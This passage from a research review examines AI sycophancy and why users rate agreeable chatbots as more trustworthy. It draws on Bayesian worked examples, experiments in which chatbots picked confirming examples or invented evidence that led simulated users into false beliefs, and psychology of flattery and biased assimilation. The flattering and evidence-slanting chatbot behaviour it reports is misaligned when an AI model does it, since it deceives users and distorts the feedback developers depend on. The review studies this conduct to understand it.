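P(good | agrees) = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50 + 1.00) ≈ 0.33

If the assistant disagrees, it can't be the flatterer, so the probability is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 0.34. The assistant's reputation for quality no longer gains from agreement or suffers from disagreement.

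The original inference worked because a good assistant's answers depend on the truth, and a well-founded belief is usually true. The owner and the assistant had each judged the same fact separately, so their agreement was evidence that the assistant knew something about it. A flattering assistant copies her belief and would give the same answer whether or not the boxes would sell, so its agreement is no evidence that it knows anything about them.

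In this example, agreement is actually evidence against honesty. Good and poor assistants both say what they think, so the probability that the owner's assistant is honest starts at 0.67. Agreement lowers it to 0.55, and disagreement raises it to 1, because the only dishonest source never disagrees. Some real sources disagree for effect, so disagreement cannot prove honesty. But an owner who takes the possibility of flattery seriously has no reason to think an assistant is more sincere because it shares her view.

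Ignoring the possibility of flattery misleads the owner more as she asks more questions. Suppose she asks about ten unrelated matters, is 80 percent sure of her own answer each time, and never finds out who was right. A flatterer agrees all ten times. If she considers only good and poor assistants, she should then be 98 percent sure that it is good. A good assistant would agree about seven times and disagree three times, which would leave her only 69 percent sure that it is good. If she had allowed for flatterers from the start, ten agreements would have made her 95 percent sure that she was talking to one.

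People may not suspect a chatbot of flattery because they expect a machine to be neutral. A human flatterer usually wants something, such as a promotion or a sale, but a chatbot has no obvious reason to please its user. It does so because of how developers trained it, which users don't see. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examines online discussions in which some users still blamed human raters for rewarding answers that affirmed their views, and others suspected a business decision to keep people engaged.

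If people hadn't thought of flattery, telling them about it should lower their trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a test of this in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same approving chatbot. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11. Both shifts are small, but they are in the direction the theory predicts.

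The theory is less able to explain why the labels did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. In the worked example, agreement raises the owner's confidence in the boxes from 0.80 to 0.90 if she ignores the possibility of flattery and to 0.86 if she allows for it, so a warning should make a reasonable listener somewhat harder to sway. The warning lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. It may still have reduced the chatbot's influence modestly, but motivated reasoning may also be part of the explanation.

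### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Chatbots usually offer reasons and examples along with a verdict, and a listener can be misled by the choice of examples even if every one of them is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe how this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. Their listener sees some initial evidence, settles on a hypothesis in proportion to how probable it seems, and tells it to a chatbot. The chatbot replies with a new example, and the listener updates by Bayes' rule:

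p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world, regardless of the listener's hypothesis. As the examples accumulate, the listener's beliefs approach the truth, provided the truth is among the hypotheses considered. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from what one would expect to see if the listener's hypothesis were true. The listener doesn't know this and treats the examples as independent evidence.

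Batista and Griffiths prove that a sycophantic chatbot's examples don't change listeners' beliefs on average. If 70 percent of listeners with the same evidence pick one hypothesis and 30 percent pick another, the chatbot draws 70 percent of its examples from the first and 30 percent from the second. People with those beliefs would expect this mix, so the group's average belief stays the same. But each listener sees examples that fit their own hypothesis, and grows more certain of it if the chatbot keeps supplying them.

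To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a classic puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind sequences of three numbers. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but the first sequence was always 2-4-6, which suggests narrower rules, such as even numbers increasing by two. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the other sequences, and the researchers varied its instructions.

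| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Present random even numbers from a prepared list | 29.5% |
| Choose sequences that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Choose sequences that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule nearly five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Their confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points between the first and last rounds, as they saw sequences that their first guess could not explain. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and by 9.5 points with the chatbot instructed to confirm guesses. It fell by 20.6 points among participants who received sequences contradicting their guess.

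The puzzle shows why a confirming example can be so persuasive. Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers increasing by two" and then sees 8-10-12. Among numbers up to 20, only eight sequences fit that guess, while 1,000 fit the rule "any three even numbers". If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under the guessed rule as under the broader one, and the participant would be right to feel much surer. But a chatbot that picks sequences to match the guess could show 8-10-12 under either rule, so the example doesn't help the participant choose between them.

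In the confirming condition, Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to use only sequences that obeyed the real rule. It could therefore make people less likely to discover the rule without saying anything false, much like the assistant that answered a question about the meal-kit plan with a true remark about investors. Praise also seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. People did not discover the rule less often with the chatbot told to be enthusiastic than with the default one, although Batista and Griffiths do not report a test of the difference.

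The gap between random sequences and the default chatbot is too large to attribute to chance, but it came from an exploratory comparison rather than one of the study's main hypotheses. People in the random condition were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1 percent, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming condition), so those who stayed may have been better at the puzzle. This difference in dropout probably doesn't explain the result, since counting those who left as failures would still leave the success rate near 25 percent.

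A more serious limitation is that the puzzle favors the theory, because the true rule was broader than most people's first guess and examples that fit the guess could never show that it was wrong. Looking for confirming cases works better when the target is rare. The task was also abstract and took about five minutes, with little at stake. Batista and Griffiths did not ask participants whether they trusted the chatbot or how they thought it chose its sequences, so the experiment shows that people failed to correct for the selection but not why.

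### Allowing for flattery

A listener who knows that a source may flatter still has to work out how often it does. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who reason perfectly about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. Some replies are impartial, while the rest present whatever evidence, real or invented, would most support that opinion. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the wrong answer.

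Users who assumed the chatbot was impartial came to believe a falsehood more often as sycophancy increased. The rise was already detectable when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users came to believe the falsehood, and the opinion each user voiced first determined whether they did.

Other simulated users knew exactly how the chatbot worked but had to infer from the conversation how often it flattered. They reached false conclusions much less often. When the chatbot flattered in 10 to 50 percent of its replies, they still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent the risk fell, because flattery that frequent was easy to detect. A chatbot that always agrees, like the one in the worked example, is therefore the easiest kind to detect. One that flatters only some of the time also gives real information, so the listener has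 good reason to keep listening.

In simulations of ideal reasoners, preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helped users who were unaware of the flattery. But a chatbot that only selected among true facts misled users who knew about the flattery more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. The rates are a poor guide to real users, but the simulations show that knowing about sycophancy doesn't fully protect a listener who can't check the facts independently.

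### What feedback about the truth changes

Suppose the owner tries the vegetarian boxes and finds out whether they sell. She can now judge the assistant by whether it was right. The table gives the probability that the assistant is good, given what it told her and whether the boxes sold.

| What the assistant did | If there are no flatterers | If a third are flatterers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, and the boxes sold | 0.64 | 0.38 |
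| Agreed, and the boxes did not sell | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Disagreed, and the boxes did not sell | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Disagreed, and the boxes sold | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Without flatterers, once she knows the outcome, she can judge an assistant by its accuracy alone. An assistant that expects her to find out therefore gains much less by slanting its answer. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory likewise predicts less bias when readers get independent evidence of the truth. If some assistants are flatterers, a correct answer is not enough to show that an assistant is good, because a flatterer that repeats her beliefs will be right 80 percent of the time if those beliefs are well founded. She learns the most when she turns out to have been wrong, since a good assistant would usually have warned her and a flatterer never would.

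People can learn from such feedback, but they are better at spotting some faults than others. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, asked people to judge which of two policies was better on an imaginary planet, using reports from four news stations. One station was helpful, one was random, one usually pointed to the wrong policy, and one was biased toward the blue policy. Judging by their choices, participants began by expecting the stations to be helpful. When they were told the right answer after every report, they learned to rely little on the random station and to treat the misleading station's reports as evidence for the other policy. On average they also partly corrected for the biased station, though many did not notice the bias.

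In a second experiment, participants saw only the opinions of another panel, whose members were each right 75 percent of the time. They still learned to distrust the misleading station, but on average they made no significant correction for the biased one. An ideal reasoner would have done almost as well with this noisy feedback as with the full answers. Flattery may be even harder to detect, because it is slanted toward the listener's own opinion, which varies from user to user.

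People may learn from a source even when they recognize that it is bad. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* describes experiments in which people learned about two slot machines from agents that sometimes lied about the payouts. Participants learned more from the more credible agents, as they should, but in one experiment they also learned from agents whose reports they should have ignored.

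Nunnari and Ottaviani found that evaluators had trouble learning how reporters behaved. In Bocconi University's *why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommends that evaluators judge experts by how accurate their statements turn out to be, rather than by the advice itself, which would reduce the incentive to misreport. Evaluators can do this for sales forecasts and company earnings, because the results eventually become known. It is much harder for the personal conflicts in which agreement raised moral trust, because the user may never learn who was in the right.

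## What do confirmation bias and self-regard add?

The owner of the meal-kit company expects vegetarian boxes to sell, but she also wants them to sell and wants to believe she has good judgment. A perfectly reasonable listener would judge an assistant by her expectations and ignore her hopes, but real people struggle to separate the two. Psychologists have studied the effects of this difficulty for decades, mostly with human speakers and printed evidence. Their findings suggest several ways an agreeable AI answer could earn a better rating than it deserves.

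### Evidence that fits a belief

People with strong opinions tend to accept supporting evidence at face value and look for faults in opposing evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) called this biased assimilation in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents with strong, consistent views. Each selected student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding. The students then rated each study's quality and persuasiveness on scales from −8 to 8.

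Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 for quality and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, so they rated both studies negatively, but the one that contradicted them lower. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found the same pattern. The table shows how many points higher each group rated the study that supported its view.

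| Group and rating | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, quality | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Supporters, persuasiveness | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Opponents, quality | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Opponents, persuasiveness | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The 1979 paper also famously reported that reading mixed evidence pushed the two sides further apart, but this claim has weaker support. Lord and colleagues relied on students' own estimates of how their attitudes had changed, and their experiment had no control group. Guess and Coppock point out that no replication comparing attitudes before and after the experiment has found this polarization. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for each side, both supporters and opponents moved toward the evidence they saw. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, by Kuhn and Lao (1996), describes polarization as "real but infrequent". Biased assimilation has held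 up better, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found a substantial amount of it across four studies.

So people can learn from unwelcome evidence even while rating it poorly. The owner might give a critical answer a low rating and then quietly change her plan because of it. This is a problem for AI training because developers collect the ratings.

Extra scrutiny helps explain the low marks. In two experiments, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. The Stanford students behaved similarly. After seeing only the findings, both groups reported shifting toward each study's conclusion. After reading about the methods and criticisms, supporters reported that even the study against deterrence had strengthened their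 support.

Detail can therefore give a reluctant reader more to reject. Readers may judge an honest assistant more harshly for explaining its assumptions and admitting its doubts, as perhaps happened with Naveed and Fain's objective persona.

People's opinions also affect whom they accept as an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) asked people to judge invented scientists with excellent credentials, including a doctorate from a major university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences (*Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade*, 2010). The researchers compared "egalitarian communitarians", who favor equality and collective responsibility, with "hierarchical individualists", who favor traditional authority and individual freedom.

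According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters, 88 percent of the egalitarian communitarians accepted a scientist who stressed the risks of global warming as a "trustworthy and knowledgeable expert". Among the hierarchical individualists, 86 percent accepted one who called the risk low. When a scientist said that concealed guns were highly dangerous, 80 percent of one group and 23 percent of the other considered him an expert.

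The researchers' broader theory is more contested. The theory predicts that telling people about a scientific consensus will polarize them further, but van der Linden (2017) argues in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that this prediction has largely failed. He was replying to Kahan's criticism of his work, so he is not a neutral judge, but the failed replications of polarization in the death penalty research give his argument some support. Neither his argument nor those failed replications affect the finding that people judge a scientist's expertise partly by the scientist's conclusion.

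All this suggests that people will think a chatbot more knowledgeable, and its reasoning better, when they like its conclusion. Cheng and colleagues found that performance trust rose with approving chatbots, which fits this prediction. But a reply that takes the user's side has to give different reasons from one that doesn't, and participants may have judged some of those reasons on their merits. A stricter test would, like the death penalty experiment, keep the chatbot's method the same and change only its conclusion.

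### Disagreement as a sign of bias

The psychologists Ross and Ward used the term "naive realism" for people's conviction that they see the world as it is. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, explain how it leads people to mistake disagreement for bias. People who think their opinions come straight from the facts expect any reasonable, informed person to share them. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, suggests that when someone disagrees, they first wonder whether that person is missing some information. Once they have ruled that out, they blame ideology, self-interest or some other bias.

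In one experiment that Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe, Stanford students gave their views on ten subjects, such as abortion rights and Hillary Clinton, then read another student's anonymous answers. They rated how far good reasons and biases had shaped each set of opinions. The more they disagreed with the other student, the fewer good reasons they saw behind that student's views, relative to biases (r = −0.47). Disagreement was linked much more strongly to seeing fewer good reasons (r = −0.58) than to seeing more bias (r = 0.18).

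A survey about American policy in Afghanistan after the September 11 attacks produced a similar pattern. Respondents thought people who shared their position had reached it about as objectively as they had themselves. They attributed the position they found least acceptable much more to influences such as wishful thinking, and much less to logic and knowledge of the region.

If people judge chatbots the same way, a user who disagrees with one will mainly think it reasoned badly. Some users will also call it biased, but a biased speaker can still be sincere. Naive realism therefore explains low ratings for reasoning or objectivity better than it explains low ratings for honesty.

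In Rathje and colleagues' experiment, people saw bias only in the chatbots that challenged their political views. This comes close to a direct test with AI. The effect may be weaker in personal conflicts, where a user can suppose that a critical chatbot wasn't told the whole story. That explanation is harder to believe on a public issue, where a chatbot may have more information than the user.

Thinking that someone is biased also changes how people treat them. In *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), Kennedy and Pronin describe a spiral in which people who disagree see each other as biased, act in ways that worsen the conflict, and so become even surer of the other side's bias. In related experiments reported by Pronin, people led to see suicide terrorists as biased favored bombing and ground strikes, while those led to see them as objective favored negotiation. The consequences are presumably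 much milder with a chatbot. A user might argue with it or switch to another, and either could get the user a more agreeable answer.

Asking raters whether agreement had influenced them probably wouldn't help much. In another experiment from the 2004 paper, some people rated themselves against their peers on several traits, while others only considered how they would rate themselves. Those who had just done the ratings thought themselves less prone to self-flattery than the others did, even when they had rated themselves above average. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross suggest that people look inward for signs of bias and, finding none, conclude that they were objective. According to Pronin's review, teaching people about the limits of introspection made them as willing to see bias in themselves as in others, but whether they would then correct their judgments was still unknown.

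### Bearers of bad news

People may also give an assistant a lower rating because its message is unwelcome, even if they fully believe it. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, ran eleven experiments on how people react to those who bring bad news. Warren (2019), in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*, describes several of them. In the first, participants could win $2 depending on whether a number drawn from a hat was odd or even. One research assistant drew the number and a colleague read it out. Losers rated the colleague less likable than winners did, although the colleague had no control over the draw.

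When participants imagined getting bad news about a skin biopsy, they thought less of the nurse who delivered it but not of a second nurse who was there to schedule a follow-up appointment. They also disliked messengers more when the news seemed hard to make sense of. For example, they rated an airport worker announcing a three-hour delay particularly low if another plane had taken the flight's departure slot. In one experiment, participants also judged the bearers of bad news less competent.

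Participants even suspected messengers of wishing them ill. Some people could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would contain an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the research assistant who told them had wanted them to guess wrong. John and colleagues found that people disliked messengers less when they knew the messengers meant well.

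The owner might therefore like an assistant less for reporting the $20 loss on each customer, and might suspect it of trying to discourage her. In the questionnaire that Cheng and colleagues used, this suspicion would lower her rating for "has goodwill" and perhaps for "is considerate". It need not lower her rating for "is truthful", since people can resent bad news without doubting it. Part of the gap in moral trust between approving and disapproving chatbots could therefore come from this dislike rather than from how honest the chatbots seem.

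Cheng and colleagues' experiments cannot show how large that part is. John and colleagues distinguish dislike of a messenger from a reaction to information one disagrees with. A chatbot that calls someone's behavior unjustified both delivers bad news and gives its own opinion, so it could provoke both reactions. The idea that good intentions help fits Cheng and colleagues' tentative finding that agreement mattered less when the reply was friendly.

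### Flattery

Earlier research studied sycophancy under other names, including flattery and ingratiation. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which applies this research to AI, finds that it consistently describes flatterers as wanting something and communicating slavishly. An onlooker may notice both traits, but the person receiving the compliment has a reason to overlook them, because insincere praise is less enjoyable.

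*Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (Vonk, 2002) examines how flattered people and onlookers differ in judging a flatterer. People who are flattered want to believe the good things they hear about themselves, so they tend to think well of the flatterer. Onlookers get no boost to their self-esteem from the flattery. They are more likely to question the flatterer's sincerity, and they judge the person less favorably.

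This is more direct evidence about perceived honesty than the research on bad news, because the target and the onlooker disagree about sincerity itself. It predicts that the owner will find the second assistant's praise of her courage more sincere than a stranger reading the same reply would.

People respond to flattery from machines too. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a guessing task. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received generic feedback. Compared with the people who received generic feedback, this second group felt better, thought they had performed better, and thought more highly of the interaction and the computer. They responded much like the people who believed the praise was sincere.

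Each group had only about 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between sincere and empty praise. The software was also far simpler than a modern chatbot, which can tailor a compliment to what the user has written. But the participants knew that the praise was automatic, so their higher opinion of the computer can't have come from thinking that it sincerely admired their work. If chatbots have the same effect, flattery could raise general ratings of quality without making an answer seem more honest.

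Recognizing flattery may not cancel its effect either. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* summarizes research by Chan and Sengupta (2010), who distinguished people's considered opinion of a flatterer from their automatic reaction, or implicit attitude. Flattery could leave a favorable implicit attitude even when people had consciously corrected for it, and this attitude influenced what followed more than their considered opinion did. That could help explain why, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a warning lowered trust in a sycophantic chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. Raters who give a quick thumbs-up may also be rewarding flattery that they would mark down on reflection.

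### Telling bias from reasonable inference

Someone who rates unwelcome evidence as weak is not necessarily biased. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks any study is equally likely to be good, with a 90 percent chance of reaching the right answer, or poor, with a 50 percent chance. She then reads one study on each side. By Bayes' rule, she should give the study she agrees with a 55 percent chance of being good and the other a 26 percent chance. The two findings cancel out, so she should remain 80 percent sure about deterrence.

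The better replications found much the same pattern, with a large difference in ratings and no polarization. Biased assimilation could therefore be a reasonable response to evidence if people have good grounds for their beliefs in the first place, though we can't tell from the numbers alone whether they do.

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants. To keep the evidence comparable, they included only experiments in which liberals and conservatives evaluated virtually identical information that favored either their own side or the other. The results were consistent with liberals and conservatives being equally biased. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019), a reply to critics, says that these experiments allow the strongest inferences about bias.

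This design ensures that neither side saw better evidence, but it doesn't remove differences in what people already expected to be true. The reader in the example would also give different marks to two studies with identical methods, purely because one reached a conclusion she found more likely.

Researchers need cases in which people's hopes and expectations differ to separate bias from inference. Suppose the owner badly wants the vegetarian boxes to sell but is 80 percent sure they won't. If she judges assistants by her expectations, she should trust a pessimistic one more, but if she judges them by her hopes, she will prefer an optimistic one. This test rarely works with political opinions, because people usually believe the position they would like to be true.

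The $2 draw comes closer. Participants had no reason to expect either an odd or an even number, so they learned nothing from the result about the person who read it out, yet they liked that person less when they lost. The empty praise in the computer experiment was equally uninformative. Both results are hard to explain as reasonable inference, but they concern liking and general regard, so they are better evidence that self-regard affects ratings than that it affects perceived honesty.

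Self-regard can also act as an expectation. In another experiment reviewed by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, pairs of people took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the researchers gave one a high score and the other a low one regardless of performance. High scorers tended to call the test valid, and low scorers tended to call it invalid. Someone with good reason to think themselves perceptive could reasonably doubt a low score. But even after reading about self-serving bias, participants thought it more likely to have affected their partner's opinion of the test than their own. Because the scores were arbitrary, both partners had the same reason to suspect themselves of bias.

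### Comparing users with onlookers

Another way to detect self-regard is to show the same conversation to an onlooker. If the user and the onlooker have the same information and expectations, reasonable inference should lead them to the same opinion of the chatbot. If the user finds the chatbot more honest than the onlooker does, the user's stake in the answer is a likely reason. Vonk's research on flattery fits this pattern.

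The comparison has two weaknesses. Users often know things that onlookers don't. An assistant might praise the owner for months of careful research, and only she would know whether she had done any. Onlookers can also be too suspicious. Pronin describes an experiment in which payment made no difference to students' own plans to donate blood, but they expected it to affect their peers. A gap between users' and onlookers' judgments therefore doesn't show which group is right. Researchers could settle that by using praise or verdicts whose accuracy they already know.

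Cheng and colleagues' vignettes contain part of such a comparison, because Reddit users who weren't involved had judged the same disputes. But those users judged the poster's behavior, not the chatbot. To test perceived honesty, researchers would need to ask outsiders who they thought was in the right, then have them rate the same replies.

Paid annotators often rate answers to questions that someone else asked, so they have less reason to enjoy flattery or resent bad news than users rating their own conversations. But an annotator who supports the death penalty will still be inclined to find fault with an answer that says it doesn't deter murder. Training on ratings from people with no personal stake would therefore reduce the effects of self-regard more than those of existing beliefs.

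## What makes an answer sound candid, and when does agreement look fake?

Even an annotator with no stake in an answer can rarely tell from the words alone whether it is sincere. People rely instead on cues such as who is speaking, what the speaker might gain, and whether the tone is warm, flat or blunt. Most research on these cues is about human speakers. It suggests that agreement often makes a speaker seem fair or honest, but can backfire when listeners see a reason for the speaker to please them.

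### The reputation of the source

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had Yale students read four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Students who read the same text saw different sources named at the end. For the submarine article, the source was either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7 percent of the class had called trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1.3 percent had called trustworthy.

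The main analysis covered 61 students, each of whom read all four articles. When the source was trusted, a net 23.0 percent of readings moved a student toward the article's conclusion, compared with 6.6 percent when it was distrusted. Distrust made students less willing to accept a conclusion, but they learned about as many facts either way, answering 84.0 percent of the quiz questions correctly when the source was trusted and 81.5 percent when it was distrusted.

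Hovland and Weiss also asked whether each author had presented both sides fairly. The table shows how often students said yes.

| Source | Student already agreed | Student disagreed or didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 78.3% | 57.9% |
| Distrusted | 60.5% | 51.9% |

Students judged a distrusted author whose conclusion matched their opinion to be fair about as often as a trusted author whose conclusion did not. The comparison is rough because each figure rests on only 43 to 79 readings. Fairness is also closer to objectivity than to honesty. But the result suggests that agreement can make an author seem fair about as much as a good reputation does. Someone comparing two answers from the same chatbot can't use its reputation to choose between them, so agreement and tone may matter more.

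Hovland and Weiss also found that, four weeks later, the students tended to separate what they had read from who had written it, and had become more willing to accept claims from the sources they distrusted. If chatbot users do the same, someone who dismisses a flattering answer today may remember its claim next month but forget why they doubted it.

### Reasons to suspect a speaker

A speaker with a good reputation can still have a reason to slant a particular message. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied how people respond to such reasons in an experiment that Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. Changing quickly could put the company in financial trouble, while changing slowly could permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor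 gave a speech in favor of protecting the environment.

Some participants learned that the candidate had previously worked with environmental or industrial interests. Others learned who was listening to the speech, either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. These details led to two different kinds of doubt:

- A candidate with an environmental background seemed sincere, but participants suspected that his background had given him a distorted view of the facts. The researchers called this a knowledge bias.
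- A candidate who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear seemed insincere, because his stated view might not be his real one. The researchers called this a reporting bias.

Both doubts made the speech less persuasive, but only the suspected reporting bias made the candidate seem dishonest. So people can distinguish a speaker who is mistaken from one who isn't being fully truthful, at least when they know something about the speaker's situation. The owner of the meal-kit company could likewise distinguish an assistant that praises her plan because it learned from too many stories about successful startups from one that praises it to please her.

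Speakers gain credibility when they say something that neither serves their interests nor pleases their audience. If a political candidate tells a company's workers that the company must clean up at once, he can't be trying to please them. He most likely believes what he says, perhaps because the facts support it. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes an experiment by Walster, Aronson and colleagues (1966) in which a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement.

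Wood cites that experiment among nine studies of speakers who defied expectations, including one by Mills and Jellison (1967) on how welcome a speech was to its audience. Such speakers generally seemed more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and were more persuasive. But in an experiment by Koeske and Crano (1968), a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them just as well as a speaker they had no expectations about.

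In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a chatbot less when it told them they were wrong, which is the opposite of what the research above seems to predict. One likely reason is that people credit a speaker for disagreeing with an audience only if they suspected the speaker of wanting to please it. Many users expect a machine to be neutral, so they may not see its criticism as brave.

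Participants in the mayoral experiment also had no stake. They began with neutral opinions and read a speech addressed to other people, whereas a chatbot user judges answers addressed to them. People who receive flattery are slower than onlookers to question it. Wood also expected that if a speaker's position is too far from the listener's own, the listener may refuse to believe that facts could have led anyone to it, and will attribute it to bias. An annotator reading someone else's conversation may therefore give an assistant more credit for unwelcome advice than the user would.

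### Warmth can raise suspicion or lower it

Wood mentions that extreme politeness could lead listeners to expect a speaker to be less than fully truthful. An assistant that praises every question may raise the same suspicion, so when it agrees, the user may think it would have agreed with anything.

But warmth can also make a speaker more persuasive. Mills (1971), in *Effect on opinion change of the communicator's liking for the audience*, gave 128 college women a speech arguing that all students should receive a broad education. They read that the speaker had delivered it to either business or engineering students, and that he had always admired one of these groups and never cared for the other. On a scale from −30 to 30, their average support for a broad education was about 9 when he had addressed the group he admired and about 6 when he had addressed the other.

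Mills had assumed that a speaker who liked his audience would be more persuasive because he seemed more sincere. However, participants rated him only more "friendly", and no more "sincere", "frank" or "earnest". Mills suggests that they were rating his general character, which might not show how sincere he seemed in that speech. They may also have been more receptive to a friendly speaker without finding him any franker. So a warm answer could influence people more without seeming more honest.

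### How well people judge sincerity

Research on lie detection gives little reason to think that these cues usually lead people to the right conclusion. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined many experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The communication researcher Timothy Levine has found that demeanor explains many of the mistakes. Some people come across as honest whether or not they are lying, while others seem shifty even when they tell the truth.

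Training can also give a language model an honest demeanor, meaning a calm, direct style in everything it writes. If the model uses that style whether or not it believes what it writes, readers can't tell from the style which statements it believes.

People are nevertheless confident that they can tell who is authentic, according to surveys in *Are You for Real?* (2022), which also reports a test of whether they can. Business students in randomly assigned teams rated their own authenticity, and several weeks later their classmates rated them too, on statements such as whether they were more sincere than strategic. Across 4,040 pairs of ratings, how authentic students considered themselves did not correlate significantly with how authentic they seemed to others.

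The students' ratings of one another's extraversion matched the self-ratings fairly well, so they weren't generally poor judges of character. But when they rated authenticity, differences between raters explained 34 to 41 percent of the variation, while differences between the people being rated explained only 4 to 6 percent. Students who thought themselves authentic tended to see others as authentic too.

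This test treats people's opinions of themselves as the standard, but someone who is strategic with everyone may not know it or admit it. Results also differ when researchers ask about particular moments. Castro (2022), in *Can We Discern Authenticity in Others?*, found that romantic partners could accurately judge how authentic the other had felt in daily life and during two kinds of conversation in the laboratory, but not after a conversation about a conflict. Strangers watching video clips of a social interaction could also judge authenticity accurately, and a preregistered replication confirmed this.

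Castro's findings are a good reason not to conclude that people can't sense sincerity. But the strangers could see the speakers, and the partners knew each other well. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has only the text, and feeling authentic is a human experience that language models may not have. The lie detection research is closer to what raters have to do, because its participants judge whether a statement matches what the speaker believes.

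Liking someone can also make them seem more authentic. Rivera, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Liking Predicts Judgments of Authenticity in Real-Time Interactions*, studied 622 people in small groups. How much people liked someone predicted how authentic they found that person better than the person's apparent mood or personality did. In the last of three studies, the researchers varied how likable certain people were, and participants judged the likable ones more authentic. An agreeable chatbot might likewise seem more sincere because users enjoy talking to it.

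### Bluntness and shared opinions

Blunt speech can seem sincere because a blunt speaker appears not to care about pleasing anyone. *Perceived authenticity as a vicarious justification for prejudice* (White and Crandall, 2022) reviews research that partly supports this. When a political candidate seems unfiltered, people infer that outside pressure doesn't affect what the candidate says, and so find the candidate more authentic. But Pillow and colleagues (2017) found that candid speech helped candidates less with people who disliked them. Rosenblum and colleagues (2020) found that politically correct language made speakers seem warmer but less authentic, and only to people who were unlikely to sympathize with the group in question.

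White and Crandall suspected that people call a blunt remark honest partly because they agree with it. In their first study, 126 people read negative remarks about Muslims, politicians, pizza, cookies and the beach, supposedly copied from the internet. They rated how far the person making each remark was being "true to themselves", "honest", "authentic" and "genuine". The more prejudiced participants were against Muslims, the more honest and authentic they found the remarks about Muslims, but they did not rate the remarks about politicians or pizza any higher. Participants who disliked politicians more also tended to rate the remarks about politicians higher, but this link was weaker and just short of statistical significance.

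These ratings are unusually relevant because one of the four questions used the word "honest". They suggest that agreement can raise perceived honesty even when the speaker isn't addressing the reader and has no reason to flatter them. However, White and Crandall measured prejudice rather than changing it, so something else about prejudiced people could explain the link. For example, people tend to assume that others share their opinions, so someone prejudiced against Muslims might think that anyone expressing the same prejudice probably means it.

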